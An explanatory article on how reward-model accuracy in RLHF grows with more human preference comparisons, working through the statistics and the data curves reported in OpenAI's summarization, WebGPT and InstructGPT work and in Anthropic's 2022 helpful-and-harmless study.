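# How much reward models gain from more human comparisons

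## Comparisons, accuracy and how to read a data curve

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a number instead of text. It takes in a prompt and a response and estimates how good people would find the response. Developers train it on human comparisons, each of which is one person's judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They use this approach because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, but most people can read two answers and pick one.

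Reward models are the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers have used to turn text predictors into assistants. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI study, describes the method in three steps. First, people compare responses from existing models. The reward model then learns to predict their choices. Finally, a second language model, called the policy, writes new responses, and training shifts it toward those the reward model scores highly. The cycle can then repeat with comparisons of the improved policy's responses.

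Developers care about the reward model's accuracy because they use its scores, including the wrong ones, to train the policy. They also care about the number of comparisons because human labels are expensive.

### From two responses to a score

An example from Stiennon and colleagues, who worked with Reddit posts, shows what a comparison involves. A 20-year-old man writes that he is going on his first date the next day. He and the girl will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. The prompt is the post, and the task is to summarize it in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). One model's summary mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. Another model's adds that this is his first date, that they are cycling there, and that he feels nervous and excited. A labeler has to decide which summary would better inform someone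 who cannot see the post. Suppose the labeler picks the fuller one.

The reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. Developers attach a small extra layer, called a head, that converts the model's internal representation of the text into one number, the score r. Say the fuller summary gets a score of r₁ = 1.2 and the sparser one r₂ = 0.4. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests, turns the two scores into a prediction:

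P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, derives the formula by giving each response a hidden strength, e^r. A response wins with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. Here the strengths are about 3.32 and 1.49, so the fuller summary should win 69% of the time. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by e^(r₁) gives the expression above. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%. A single score therefore means nothing without another to compare it with.

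Training compares this prediction with what the labeler actually chose. The penalty for each comparison, called the loss, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37, if the labeler chose the fuller summary, and −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, if the labeler chose the sparser one. A model that gave both summaries the same score would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, whichever the labeler chose. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons, which amounts to making the labelers' choices as probable as possible under the model.

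The loss also determines how much the model learns from each comparison. Its slope with respect to the score gap has size 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. In the example, this is 0.31 if the labeler agrees with the model and 0.69 if not. A comparison that the model already predicts correctly with 99% confidence hardly changes it. This is one plausible reason why the model learns less from later comparisons than from early ones, because it can already predict more of them correctly.

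Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training the reward model. As Lambert points out, both responses can be wrong, and the comparison records only which was better. Developers usually train on each comparison only once, since further passes tend to make the model memorize its training data.

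### What accuracy measures

To check whether a reward model generalizes, developers set some comparisons aside before training and test the model on them afterwards. Accuracy is the share of these held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response that the human preferred. If it does so in 630 out of 1,000, its accuracy is 63%. Guessing gives 50%, so this model is 13 percentage points ("points" from here on) above chance. The highest achievable accuracy is below 100%, because people often disagree about which response is better and no model can match contradictory labels.

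*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) calls accuracy the primary way of evaluating reward models, and defines it as agreement with the true reward on how to rank pairs of responses. Accuracy depends only on the order, so a model that scores the preferred response 0.01 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 3 higher, although their training losses are very different. A reward model's score margins can therefore become a better measure of confidence, and its loss can fall, while its accuracy stays the same.

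Accuracy also depends heavily on the test. The same model will score higher on pairs in which one response is plainly bad than on close calls. The number of responses to choose from matters as well. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public benchmark for reward models, mostly asks the model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A score of 63% is therefore further above chance on that test than on pairs, where guessing gives 50%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that even a well-built benchmark can mislead if its prompts and responses differ from those the reward model will score when it is used to train a policy.

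Comparing the accuracy of two companies' reward models makes little sense when each company used its own test set. The change in accuracy on a fixed test as the training data grows can be compared more meaningfully across studies. The difficulty of the test still affects this change, but the comparison at least leaves out the starting accuracy.

### The log-linear curve

A graph of performance against the amount of training data is called a learning curve. To draw one for a reward model, researchers train several copies on datasets of increasing size and test all of them on the same held-out comparisons. The pattern that researchers most often describe for reward models is log-linear, meaning that accuracy rises by the same amount each time the data doubles. With A for accuracy in points and D for the number of training comparisons:

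A = a + b·ln D

The constant a sets the level and b sets the steepness. Three quantities follow from this equation.

The gain per doubling, g, is the accuracy at 2D minus the accuracy at D. That is b·ln(2D) − b·ln D, which simplifies to b·ln 2, or about 0.69b. The gain does not depend on D, so going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 brings the same gain as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

The gain from one more comparison is the slope of the curve, b/D. With ten times the data, each additional comparison adds a tenth as much.

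The third quantity is the number of extra comparisons needed for one more point. If x is that number, then b·ln((D + x)/D) = 1. Solving for x and replacing b with g/ln 2 gives

x = D(2^(1/g) − 1)

| Gain per doubling (points) | Extra comparisons for one more point, from 10,000 | Extra comparisons for one more point, from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 4,100 | 41,000 |
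| 3 | 2,600 | 26,000 |

The number of extra comparisons needed to gain one more point of accuracy grows in proportion to the number already collected. It also depends heavily on g, the gain per doubling, and triples if g falls from 1 point to 0.5. Stiennon and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.1 points per doubling between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. At that rate, one more point takes about 7,000 extra comparisons for a developer who has 8,000 and about 56,000 for one who has 64,000.

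On a log-linear curve, the point where diminishing returns begin depends on the unit. Returns per comparison diminish from the start, because b/D falls with every comparison added. Each doubling, however, adds the same amount while the line stays straight, so returns per doubling diminish only where the curve bends. A plateau is a stretch where a further doubling adds nothing measurable.

The choice of graph can hide this. On an ordinary axis, the curve for the gain of 1.1 points per doubling from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons seems to flatten out, because the last doubling takes up more than half the width but contributes a third of the rise. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, the same data form a straight line. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), a review of such curves across machine learning, recommends considering logarithmic axes partly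 because an ordinary axis can mask small but real gains.

They are also sceptical of the logarithmic formula, one of 14 that they list. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and a logarithm grows without limit, so the formula must eventually fail. In the studies they review, the formula that most often fits well is a power law with an offset, in which the error shrinks toward a floor and each doubling of the data removes a fixed fraction of the error above that floor. Some learners get worse with more data, at least for a while.

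A power law and a log-linear curve are hard to tell apart over a short range. If the power law has an exponent of −0.2, each doubling of the data adds 87% as much as the one before. That exponent is within the range of −0.07 to −0.35 that Viering and Loog report from a large study of translation, language, image and speech models. With it, three doublings might add 1.26, 1.10 and 0.96 points, for a total of 3.3. A log-linear curve that rises 1.1 points per doubling also adds 3.3, and the two curves never differ by more than 0.2 points in between. Over the next ten doublings, however, the log-linear curve rises another 11 points while the power law rises fewer than 5. A straight line is therefore a fair summary of the observed points but a weak basis for predicting the effect of a thousand times more data.

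Diminishing returns in the policy must be measured separately. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the quality a policy can reach grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is slower still.

A developer also can't tell from a straight line when to stop labeling. Viering and Loog describe the usual remedy, which is to label some data, fit a curve, extrapolate it a little way, and stop once the expected improvement is worth less than the labels would cost. To do this, the developer needs to know how much a point of accuracy is worth, which the curve doesn't show.

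### How small a gain a test set can detect

A different sample of test comparisons would have given a slightly different accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, gives the standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of test items. With 1,000 test comparisons and an accuracy of 63%, the standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way, from 60% to 66%.

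A standard error of 1.5 points is larger than the 1.1-point gain from doubling the data in the summarization study. If the two reward models are scored on different test sets of that size, both measurements contribute error, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. The gap between the models then has to exceed 4 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. For a gain of 1.1 points to be significant, each test set would need nearly 15,000 comparisons.

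Models that take the same test can be compared more finely. Much of the chance variation comes from whether the sample happened to contain easy or hard items, and this moves both scores in the same direction and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Miller's formula for such a paired comparison subtracts a term that grows with the correlation between the two models' results:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2·SE₁·SE₂·correlation)

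With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.2 points to 1.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observed a similar pattern across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of language models, with the error of a paired difference usually about as large as the error of one model's score. Two reward models that differ only in the amount of training data may well be more strongly correlated than that. If they disagree on 10% of the test comparisons, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point with 1,000 comparisons, and about 3,200 comparisons are enough for a gain of 1.1 points to pass the threshold.

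These formulas leave out two other sources of error. First, they assume that the test comparisons are independent, but several may come from the same conversation or concern the same prompt. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. Second, a reward model trained on a different random 8,000 comparisons, or on the same ones in a different order, would come out slightly different, and a larger test set doesn't reduce this variation. Viering and Loog advise averaging over many training sets of each size, which becomes expensive when every point on the curve requires training a large language model.

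A whole curve is more informative than a single step. Suppose accuracy rises 3.3 points over three doublings of the training data, measured on a shared test set of 1,000 comparisons, with a paired standard error of 1.5 points for the difference between the two ends. The average gain is 1.1 points per doubling, with a standard error of 0.5. The rise is probably real, but its slope is uncertain, and the number of comparisons needed to gain another point depends on that slope. At 1.6 points per doubling, one standard error above the estimate, another point would require about 50% more comparisons than the developer already has. At 0.6, one standard error below, the developer would have to add more than twice as many comparisons as it already has, about four times the addition needed at the higher slope.

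## OpenAI's summarization and WebGPT experiments, 2020–2021

OpenAI made the two earliest measurements of how much a reward model's accuracy improves when the number of human comparisons doubles, in its 2020 summarization experiment and its 2021 WebGPT experiment. Researchers varied the number of comparisons and the size of the reward model in both experiments, and more comparisons raised accuracy each time. Doubling the model's size helped more than doubling the comparisons in the summarization experiment, but less in the WebGPT experiment.

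### Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the comparisons and about 1.8 with each doubling of the parameters.

Increasing the number of human comparisons eightfold, or three doublings, added about 3.3 points. Increasing the model's size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, or 6.3 doublings, would add about 11 points at 1.8 points per doubling. At these rates, doubling the model's size added about as much as tripling the number of comparisons.

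The team labeled the comparisons in batches as its summarization models improved. The first 10,800 or so involved only human-written summaries and the output of a single early model. Later batches included more than 8,000 comparisons between two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning, the kind people found hardest to judge. Stiennon and colleagues don't say whether their smaller training sets were random samples of the whole collection or simply its earliest batches. If they were the earliest batches, the 1.1 points would partly reflect a changing mix of comparisons.

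The order of the data and the random starting values of the head also affected the results, so for their main reward models the team trained between 3 and 10 copies that differed only in these two factors and kept the best one. The choice of starting model can matter as much. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained a Google model on the released version of the same dataset, about 92,000 comparisons. Its accuracy was 79.3% when they started from the original language model and 78.7% when they started from a version already trained to write summaries. That 0.6-point difference is more than half of what Stiennon and colleagues gained from doubling their data.

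Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) replicated the effect of model size in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They trained open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the released comparisons, using four random seeds, and larger reward models were again more accurate. The test was fairly demanding because the held-out comparisons cover 241 pairings of summary sources, while the training comparisons cover only 47.

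The exact size of the effect is less certain. Stiennon and colleagues also checked how often their finished reward models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labelers on summaries from particular sources. The larger reward model agreed 5.0 points more often on summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human-written ones, but only 2.2 points more often on summaries by a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained the same way. The two reward models are 2.4 doublings apart in size, so the gain per doubling was 2.1 points on the first test and 0.9 on the second. The standard errors of these accuracies are between 1 and 2 points, so chance could explain the difference between the two gains.

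### Answers with web references

WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that could search the web through a text-only browser and write an answer with quoted references. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained reward models to rank its answers. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

A WebGPT comparison took much more work than choosing between two short summaries. In the full procedure, a labeler read both answers, rated how trustworthy their references were, marked how well the references supported each claim, and gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. The team used only this verdict for training, after reducing it to better, worse or equally good. For ties, they trained the reward model to predict a 50% chance of either answer winning.

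Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons, using about 16,000 to train the final reward models and the other 5,500 for evaluation. To measure the effect of data, they trained models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on varying proportions of the comparisons (the proportions appear only on a graph). Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points and doubling the parameters raised it by about 0.4, although they describe the trends with model size as "noisier".

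At WebGPT's 1.8 points per doubling, a developer with 16,000 comparisons needs about 7,500 more to gain a point. At the summarization study's 1.1 points, the same developer would need about 14,000 more. Doubling the model's size added far less, only 0.4 points. The largest WebGPT reward model had 230 times as many parameters as the smallest, or nearly eight doublings, which add up to about 3 points. Matching the gain from doubling the comparisons would have taken a model about 23 times as large.

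| | Reddit summaries (2020) | Web answers (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | 8,000 to 64,000 | Varying proportions of the dataset, up to about 16,000 |
| Reward models | Seven, 160 million to 13 billion parameters | Three sizes, 760 million to 175 billion parameters |
| Gain per doubling of comparisons (points) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Gain per doubling of parameters (points) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Total gain from smallest to largest model (points) | About 11 | About 3 |

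### Why the order reversed

The gain from data differs by 0.7 points between the two experiments, and the gain from model size differs by 1.4. If doubling the WebGPT comparisons had added only 1.1 points, as in the summarization experiments, it would still have helped more than doubling model size. The reversal therefore comes mainly from how little larger models helped in WebGPT. Neither team ran an experiment to explain this, but their numbers and some later studies make it possible to test the likely explanations.

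Diminishing returns to model size may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. WebGPT's models may already have been so large that further increases in size added little. As later evidence for this, *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a report on training a Chinese chatbot, describes only a marginal gain in accuracy from a reward model with 6 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, and interprets this as a sign that the benefits of scale are limited. But the two OpenAI experiments overlap between 760 million and 13 billion parameters, a range of about four doublings. Even if WebGPT's whole 3-point rise came within that range, and the step from 13 to 175 billion parameters added nothing, the gain would be about 0.8 points per doubling, which is less than half of the gain in the summarization study.

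The two studies would match in the range they share only if WebGPT's 175-billion-parameter reward model were about 4 points less accurate than its 13-billion-parameter one. This could happen if training went badly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by another OpenAI team, describes reward models of that size as less stable to train, though potentially better. Such a drop in accuracy seems unlikely here, because Nakano and colleagues chose a 175-billion-parameter reward model to judge other models and found that it predicted human preferences well.

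With only three model sizes, measurement noise is a concern, but it would have to be very large to explain the difference from the summarization study. The biggest WebGPT reward model scored 3 points higher than the smallest, and it would have needed a 14-point lead to match that study. A test on 5,500 comparisons has a standard error of only about 0.6 points, so the choice of test comparisons cannot account for this gap. Uneven tuning doesn't explain it either, because Nakano and colleagues put less effort into choosing training settings for the two smaller sizes. That should have held those models back and made the advantage of size look bigger than it was.

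The noise limits how precisely anyone can compare the studies. Both teams summarized their results as a single rounded number per doubling, without a fitted equation or a confidence interval for the slope. The summarization sweep covers only three doublings, and the difference between 1.1 and 1.8 points could be partly chance.

The amount of data is a better explanation for that smaller difference. WebGPT had at most 16,000 training comparisons, and early doublings may add more than later ones. If the summarization results follow a power law with an exponent of −0.2, as in the earlier example, instead of a straight line, doubling from 8,000 to 16,000 comparisons would add about 1.3 points, and doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 would add about 1.7. This could account for about half of the gap between the two gains from data if WebGPT's smallest training sets had around 2,000 comparisons, but both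 that number and the exponent are assumptions.

Later evidence suggests that having less data should have made model size matter more in WebGPT, not less. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. On all four, the larger models gained less from each doubling of the data. A large model's lead over a small one should therefore be widest when there are few comparisons and shrink as they accumulate. WebGPT had fewer comparisons and larger models than the summarization study, so it should have shown a stronger effect of size and a weaker effect of data. Its results were the opposite on both, although Shen and colleagues' models came from different families and were much smaller than GPT-3.

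The remaining possible explanation is the task itself. Label noise was probably similar in the two studies, since labelers agreed with each other at nearly the same rate in both. But a WebGPT reward model had to learn an unusual standard, in which an unsupported claim counts against an answer more than a missing detail does. Language models see few examples of this standard before training on the comparisons, so extra comparisons might teach them more than extra parameters would. However, Nakano and colleagues could not significantly improve accuracy by training reward models to predict some of the labelers' other ratings, which should have made the standard easier to learn. This is mild evidence against the explanation. One could also argue that size should matter more for WebGPT, because checking claims against references takes careful reading, which larger models do better. The explanation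 therefore remains a conjecture.

The evidence is better for the broader claim that the gain per doubling depends on the dataset. Shen and colleagues used the same models on every dataset, so differences between models can't explain why the gains differed. The gain was highest on SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, where it averaged between 2.4 and 4.7 points depending on the model. Reaching 95% of final accuracy took at least half of SafeRLHF, but only 10% to 25% of a much larger dataset from Anthropic. The number of comparisons doesn't explain this, because another of the four datasets was about the same size as SafeRLHF but had smaller gains. A difference of 0.7 points between summaries and web answers is therefore unsurprising, although nobody has identified which feature of the comparisons causes it.

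The measured gain from more data also depends on the test. When Shen and colleagues tested their models on a public benchmark instead of held-out comparisons from the same dataset, more data often brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the score. Stiennon and colleagues tested their finished reward models on summaries of news articles, but they report the gain per doubling of the data only for Reddit posts. Nakano and colleagues likewise report it for only one pool of questions.

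*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) shows how much the source of the comparisons can matter. It compared a reward model trained on 5,000 summary comparisons collected for the paper with one trained on 90,000 from the OpenAI dataset. On held-out comparisons from the paper's own collection, the first model was 73.4% accurate and the second 68.6%, each with an uncertainty of about 2 points. At 1.1 points per doubling, having 18 times as many comparisons should have raised the second model's accuracy by 4.6 points. It scored almost 5 points lower than the first because its training comparisons came from a different source than the test comparisons.

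## Anthropic's log-linear fit, 2022

OpenAI's two experiments each dealt with a single narrow task, while Anthropic measured the effect of more comparisons in open-ended conversation, where people can ask an assistant for anything. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models of seven sizes and fitted one equation that predicts accuracy from model size and the number of comparisons. The equation can be read in two ways. Doubling the comparisons adds about 1.04 points of accuracy on the likelier reading, almost as much as in the summarization experiment, but only 0.45 points on the other.

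### Two responses at every turn

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two responses, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-only task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one in training.

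The models that wrote the responses improved during the project, and Bai and colleagues grouped the comparisons accordingly:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base: an early assistant, before any reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling: the best of several responses (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
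| Online: policies after reinforcement learning, updated about once a week | 22,000 | None |

Anthropic drew most of its results, including the data curves, from the base and rejection-sampling groups, which together contain 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. By default, it held out 5% for testing, which left about 91,000 helpfulness comparisons for training.

Workers also marked how strongly they preferred a response, and the team discarded comparisons with the weakest preference. This probably made the test easier, because it removed many of the closest comparisons. Comparisons from the same conversation also share much of their text. At about four per conversation, the 96,000 helpfulness comparisons come from only about 24,000 conversations.

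The seven reward models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. This range covers 12 doublings, about twice as many as in the summarization experiment. Before training on these human comparisons, all seven models had an extra stage of training on comparisons made from public web data. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) developed this method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to reduce the need for human labels.

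### One run instead of many

Bai and colleagues trained each reward model on a single pass through the comparisons and tested it along the way, which took less compute than training a separate model on each dataset size. Because the model never saw the same comparison twice, its accuracy after the first 10,000 is an estimate of the accuracy it would reach with a dataset of that size. One run per model size therefore produced a full curve of accuracy against dataset size.

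The estimate is imperfect because a model halfway through a run differs from one that has finished. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, and developers usually lower it toward the end so that the model can settle. Bai and colleagues kept it fixed. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) describes how much lowering it can help in ordinary language-model training. When the researchers held the learning rate constant and then lowered it over the last 20% of the steps, the loss fell sharply during that phase, and scores rose on some benchmarks but not all.

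Each point on Anthropic's curves may therefore understate what a finished run on the same comparisons would have reached. If the shortfall is the same everywhere, the curves are too low but their slopes are right. The curves understate the gain per doubling if lowering the learning rate helps more after 80,000 comparisons than after 10,000, and overstate it if lowering the rate helps less.

A fixed learning rate does avoid a different distortion. Many developers lower the rate gradually over the whole run, which benefits later measurements but not earlier ones, so part of the rise in such a curve would come from the schedule rather than the data. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), most scaling studies have trained a separate model for each amount of data because of concern about such schedules. But in its own experiments, fits that used whole training curves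 predicted losses well, and that method takes less compute.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of how researchers fit scaling laws, reports that several teams drop early measurements because models trained on very little data can skew the fit. Bai and colleagues don't say which part of their curves they fitted.

A single run hides some of the noise. The model at 40,000 comparisons is the model at 20,000 with more training, so an unlucky start can affect every later point, and the curve looks smoother than a series of separate runs would. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of variation on Anthropic's data in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes on half of the base helpfulness comparisons, changing only the random seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.4 to 0.7 points, depending on the size. That is about half the gain from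 doubling the comparisons under the likelier reading of Anthropic's equation, and at least about as large as the whole gain under the other reading. Fitting seven curves together averages out some of the noise, but not errors that all seven share, such as those from a common test set.

### An equation without a base

Bai and colleagues fitted their equation to the helpfulness data alone:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015·log(D/80,000)

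P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The equation predicts 72% when P is 100 billion and D is 80,000, because both logarithms are then zero. Anthropic's largest model had 52 billion parameters. For that model, the equation predicts about 71.5% at 80,000 comparisons and reaches 72% at about 109,000.

The equation doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. Doubling the comparisons adds 1.04 percentage points (0.015 × 0.693) if the logarithm is natural, or 0.45 percentage points (0.015 × 0.301) if it is base 10.

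Bai and colleagues wanted to know whether to invest in more data or in larger models. Doubling the comparisons adds 2.1 times as much accuracy as doubling the parameters (0.015 divided by 0.007), whichever base the logarithms use. Getting the same gain from size alone would take a model about 4.4 times as large. Model size therefore mattered less for conversation than for OpenAI's summaries, but more than for the answers of OpenAI's WebGPT.

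The size of the gain, however, does depend on the base of the logarithm. One way to check the base is to compare the equation's predictions with Anthropic's graph of the helpfulness curves. Between the models with 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the equation predicts a difference of 5.8 points with natural logarithms and 2.5 with base 10. Bai and colleagues give no accuracies for the individual curves, so readers have to estimate the difference on the graph by eye.

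Their notation elsewhere is stronger evidence that "log" means the natural logarithm. In the next appendix, they convert Elo ratings (a scale borrowed from chess) into reward-model scores by multiplying by (log 10)/400, which they give as about 1/174. This is correct for natural logarithms, while base 10 would give 1/400. They also put log 64 at about 4.2, which is its natural logarithm; its base-10 logarithm is about 1.8.

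An outside measurement also fits natural logarithms better than base 10. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, average accuracy on the helpfulness data rose from 66.7% with 220 million parameters to 69.2% with 3 billion, a gain of 2.5 points. Anthropic's equation predicts a gain of 1.8 points with natural logarithms and 0.8 with base 10. This is only a rough check, because the experiment used Google's T5 models, which have a different design, and trained them on much less data.

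Shen and colleagues' models reached 95% of their final accuracy with 10% to 25% of Anthropic's public dataset, which allows a similar check on the slope for data. If final accuracy is 72%, then 95% of it is 68.4%, or 3.6 points lower. The equation reaches that level with 9% of the data if the logarithms are natural, but with only 0.4% if they are base 10. Natural logarithms come much closer to the observed range, though an exact match would be surprising because the dataset mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

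### From 72% to 80%

With natural logarithms, solving the equation for the number of comparisons that a 100-billion-parameter model needs to reach accuracy A gives

D = 80,000·e^((A − 0.72)/0.015)

Each additional point multiplies the required number of comparisons by 1.95. With base 10, the multiplier is 4.6.

| | Natural logarithm | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per doubling of comparisons (points) | 1.04 | 0.45 |
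| Gain per doubling of parameters (points) | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Comparisons needed for 73% | 156,000 | 371,000 |
| Comparisons needed for 75% | 590,000 | 8 million |
| Comparisons needed for 80% | 16.6 million | 17 billion |

The natural-logarithm figure for 73% is a modest extrapolation, less than one doubling beyond the 91,000 training comparisons. The figure for 80% is more than seven doublings beyond them, far enough that small errors in the equation cause large errors in the estimate. With rounding, the printed 0.015 could stand for any value from 0.0145 to 0.0155, and the 0.72 for any value from 0.715 to 0.725. That alone means 80% could take anywhere from 10 million to 28 million comparisons.

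The projection depends even more on the shape of the curve. Bai and colleagues describe their fit as rough, so the true curve could bend slightly. Suppose accuracy follows the power law from the earlier examples, in which each doubling adds 87% as much as the one before. If the doubling that ended at 80,000 comparisons added 1.04 points, the next would add 0.91 and the one after it 0.79. All the doublings after 80,000 would together add only 7 points, so accuracy would level off at 79%. Reaching 75% would take about 1.3 million comparisons, instead of 590,000 under the log-linear fit.

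Disagreement between people could also flatten the curve. When Anthropic's researchers labeled some of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

The equation also assumes that every model gains the same amount from a doubling of the data, because it adds a term for size to a term for data. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, larger models gained less, including on Anthropic's data. If the same was true in Anthropic's experiment, 1.04 points is an average over seven sizes, and the largest models gained less. The extrapolation from 72% would then be too optimistic, since it applies the average slope to a model larger than any of the seven.

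A developer who collected millions of comparisons would probably not keep collecting the same kind. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model, trained on all their data, on held-out comparisons from each stage of the project. It was 74% accurate on the base group, 70% on rejection-sampling and 67% on online. They take this as a sign that good responses become harder to tell apart as they improve. The 7-point drop from base to online equals the gain on a fixed test from nearly seven doublings of the data. A team that keeps improving its policy could therefore see accuracy on its newest comparisons fall while its dataset grows.

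Those harder comparisons were still valuable. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 base comparisons and another on the same number split evenly between the three groups, then used each to train a policy. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed-data reward model. The equation can't explain this difference, because D was the same for both reward models.

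Later research gives more general reasons for caution. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed attempts to predict language models' performance on particular tasks from their pretraining loss. A linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. Anthropic's prediction is of a different kind, but it also relies on a simple line to forecast performance. Aouad and colleagues have since tested a range from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but they used simulated annotators and measured the reward of the chosen responses instead of accuracy.

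### Where the pattern broke down

The equation describes Anthropic's most regular results. When Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, accuracy still rose roughly log-linearly, but less consistently than when they used either kind alone. They suggest this is because the harmlessness data come from a different distribution.

In other experiments in the same paper, a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. This conflict could arise if, for example, a detailed answer is usually better in the helpfulness data while a refusal is often better in the harmlessness data. A model trained on both may have to distinguish the two kinds of request before it can score the response.

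Smaller models were worse at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. A learning curve on mixed data therefore combines progress on each task with progress at telling the two apart, and there is little reason to expect the result to be a straight line.

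Large reward models trained on both Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's summary comparisons did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone. The irregularity is therefore more likely to come from conflicting standards than from variety in the data.

When Bai and colleagues trained their seven models on the summary comparisons alone, the learning curves changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and they concluded that simple predictions would be difficult. They speculated that the change was related to the summaries having come from a model with about 6 billion parameters.

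The models in OpenAI's own summarization experiment span this change, so their gain per doubling of model size could be an average over a sudden jump and slower gains on either side. Eisenstein and colleagues also found uneven gains on the summary data. Accuracy rose from 65.8% to 69.3% and then 71.4% as their models grew from 220 million to 770 million and 3 billion parameters, but an even larger T5 model reached 79.5%. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, moving to that largest model added only 2.3 points. The largest model was a single public one, while the team trained the smaller ones from scratch, so differences in initial training may explain part of the 8-point jump. Those differences are less likely to explain why the jump was so much larger on summaries than on conversations.

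## InstructGPT and the problem of counting comparisons

The data curves from OpenAI and Anthropic have the number of comparisons on one axis, which is useful only if everyone counts comparisons the same way. InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in 2022, shows why this is difficult. Its labelers ranked several responses at a time, so its reward model had either about 33,000 training examples or as many as 1.2 million, depending on what counts as an example.

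### From 33,207 rankings to a million pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model's training set contained 33,207 prompts. Labelers wrote 6,623 of them, and the other 26,584 came from customers of an earlier version of the model. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between 4 and 9 responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. The total would be about 199,000 if every ranking had 4 responses and 1.2 million if every ranking had 9. The team dropped ties, so the actual number was somewhat lower than the rankings imply.

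InstructGPT does not plot reward model accuracy against the amount of data, so it shows how much data one developer found sufficient but not where returns began to diminish.

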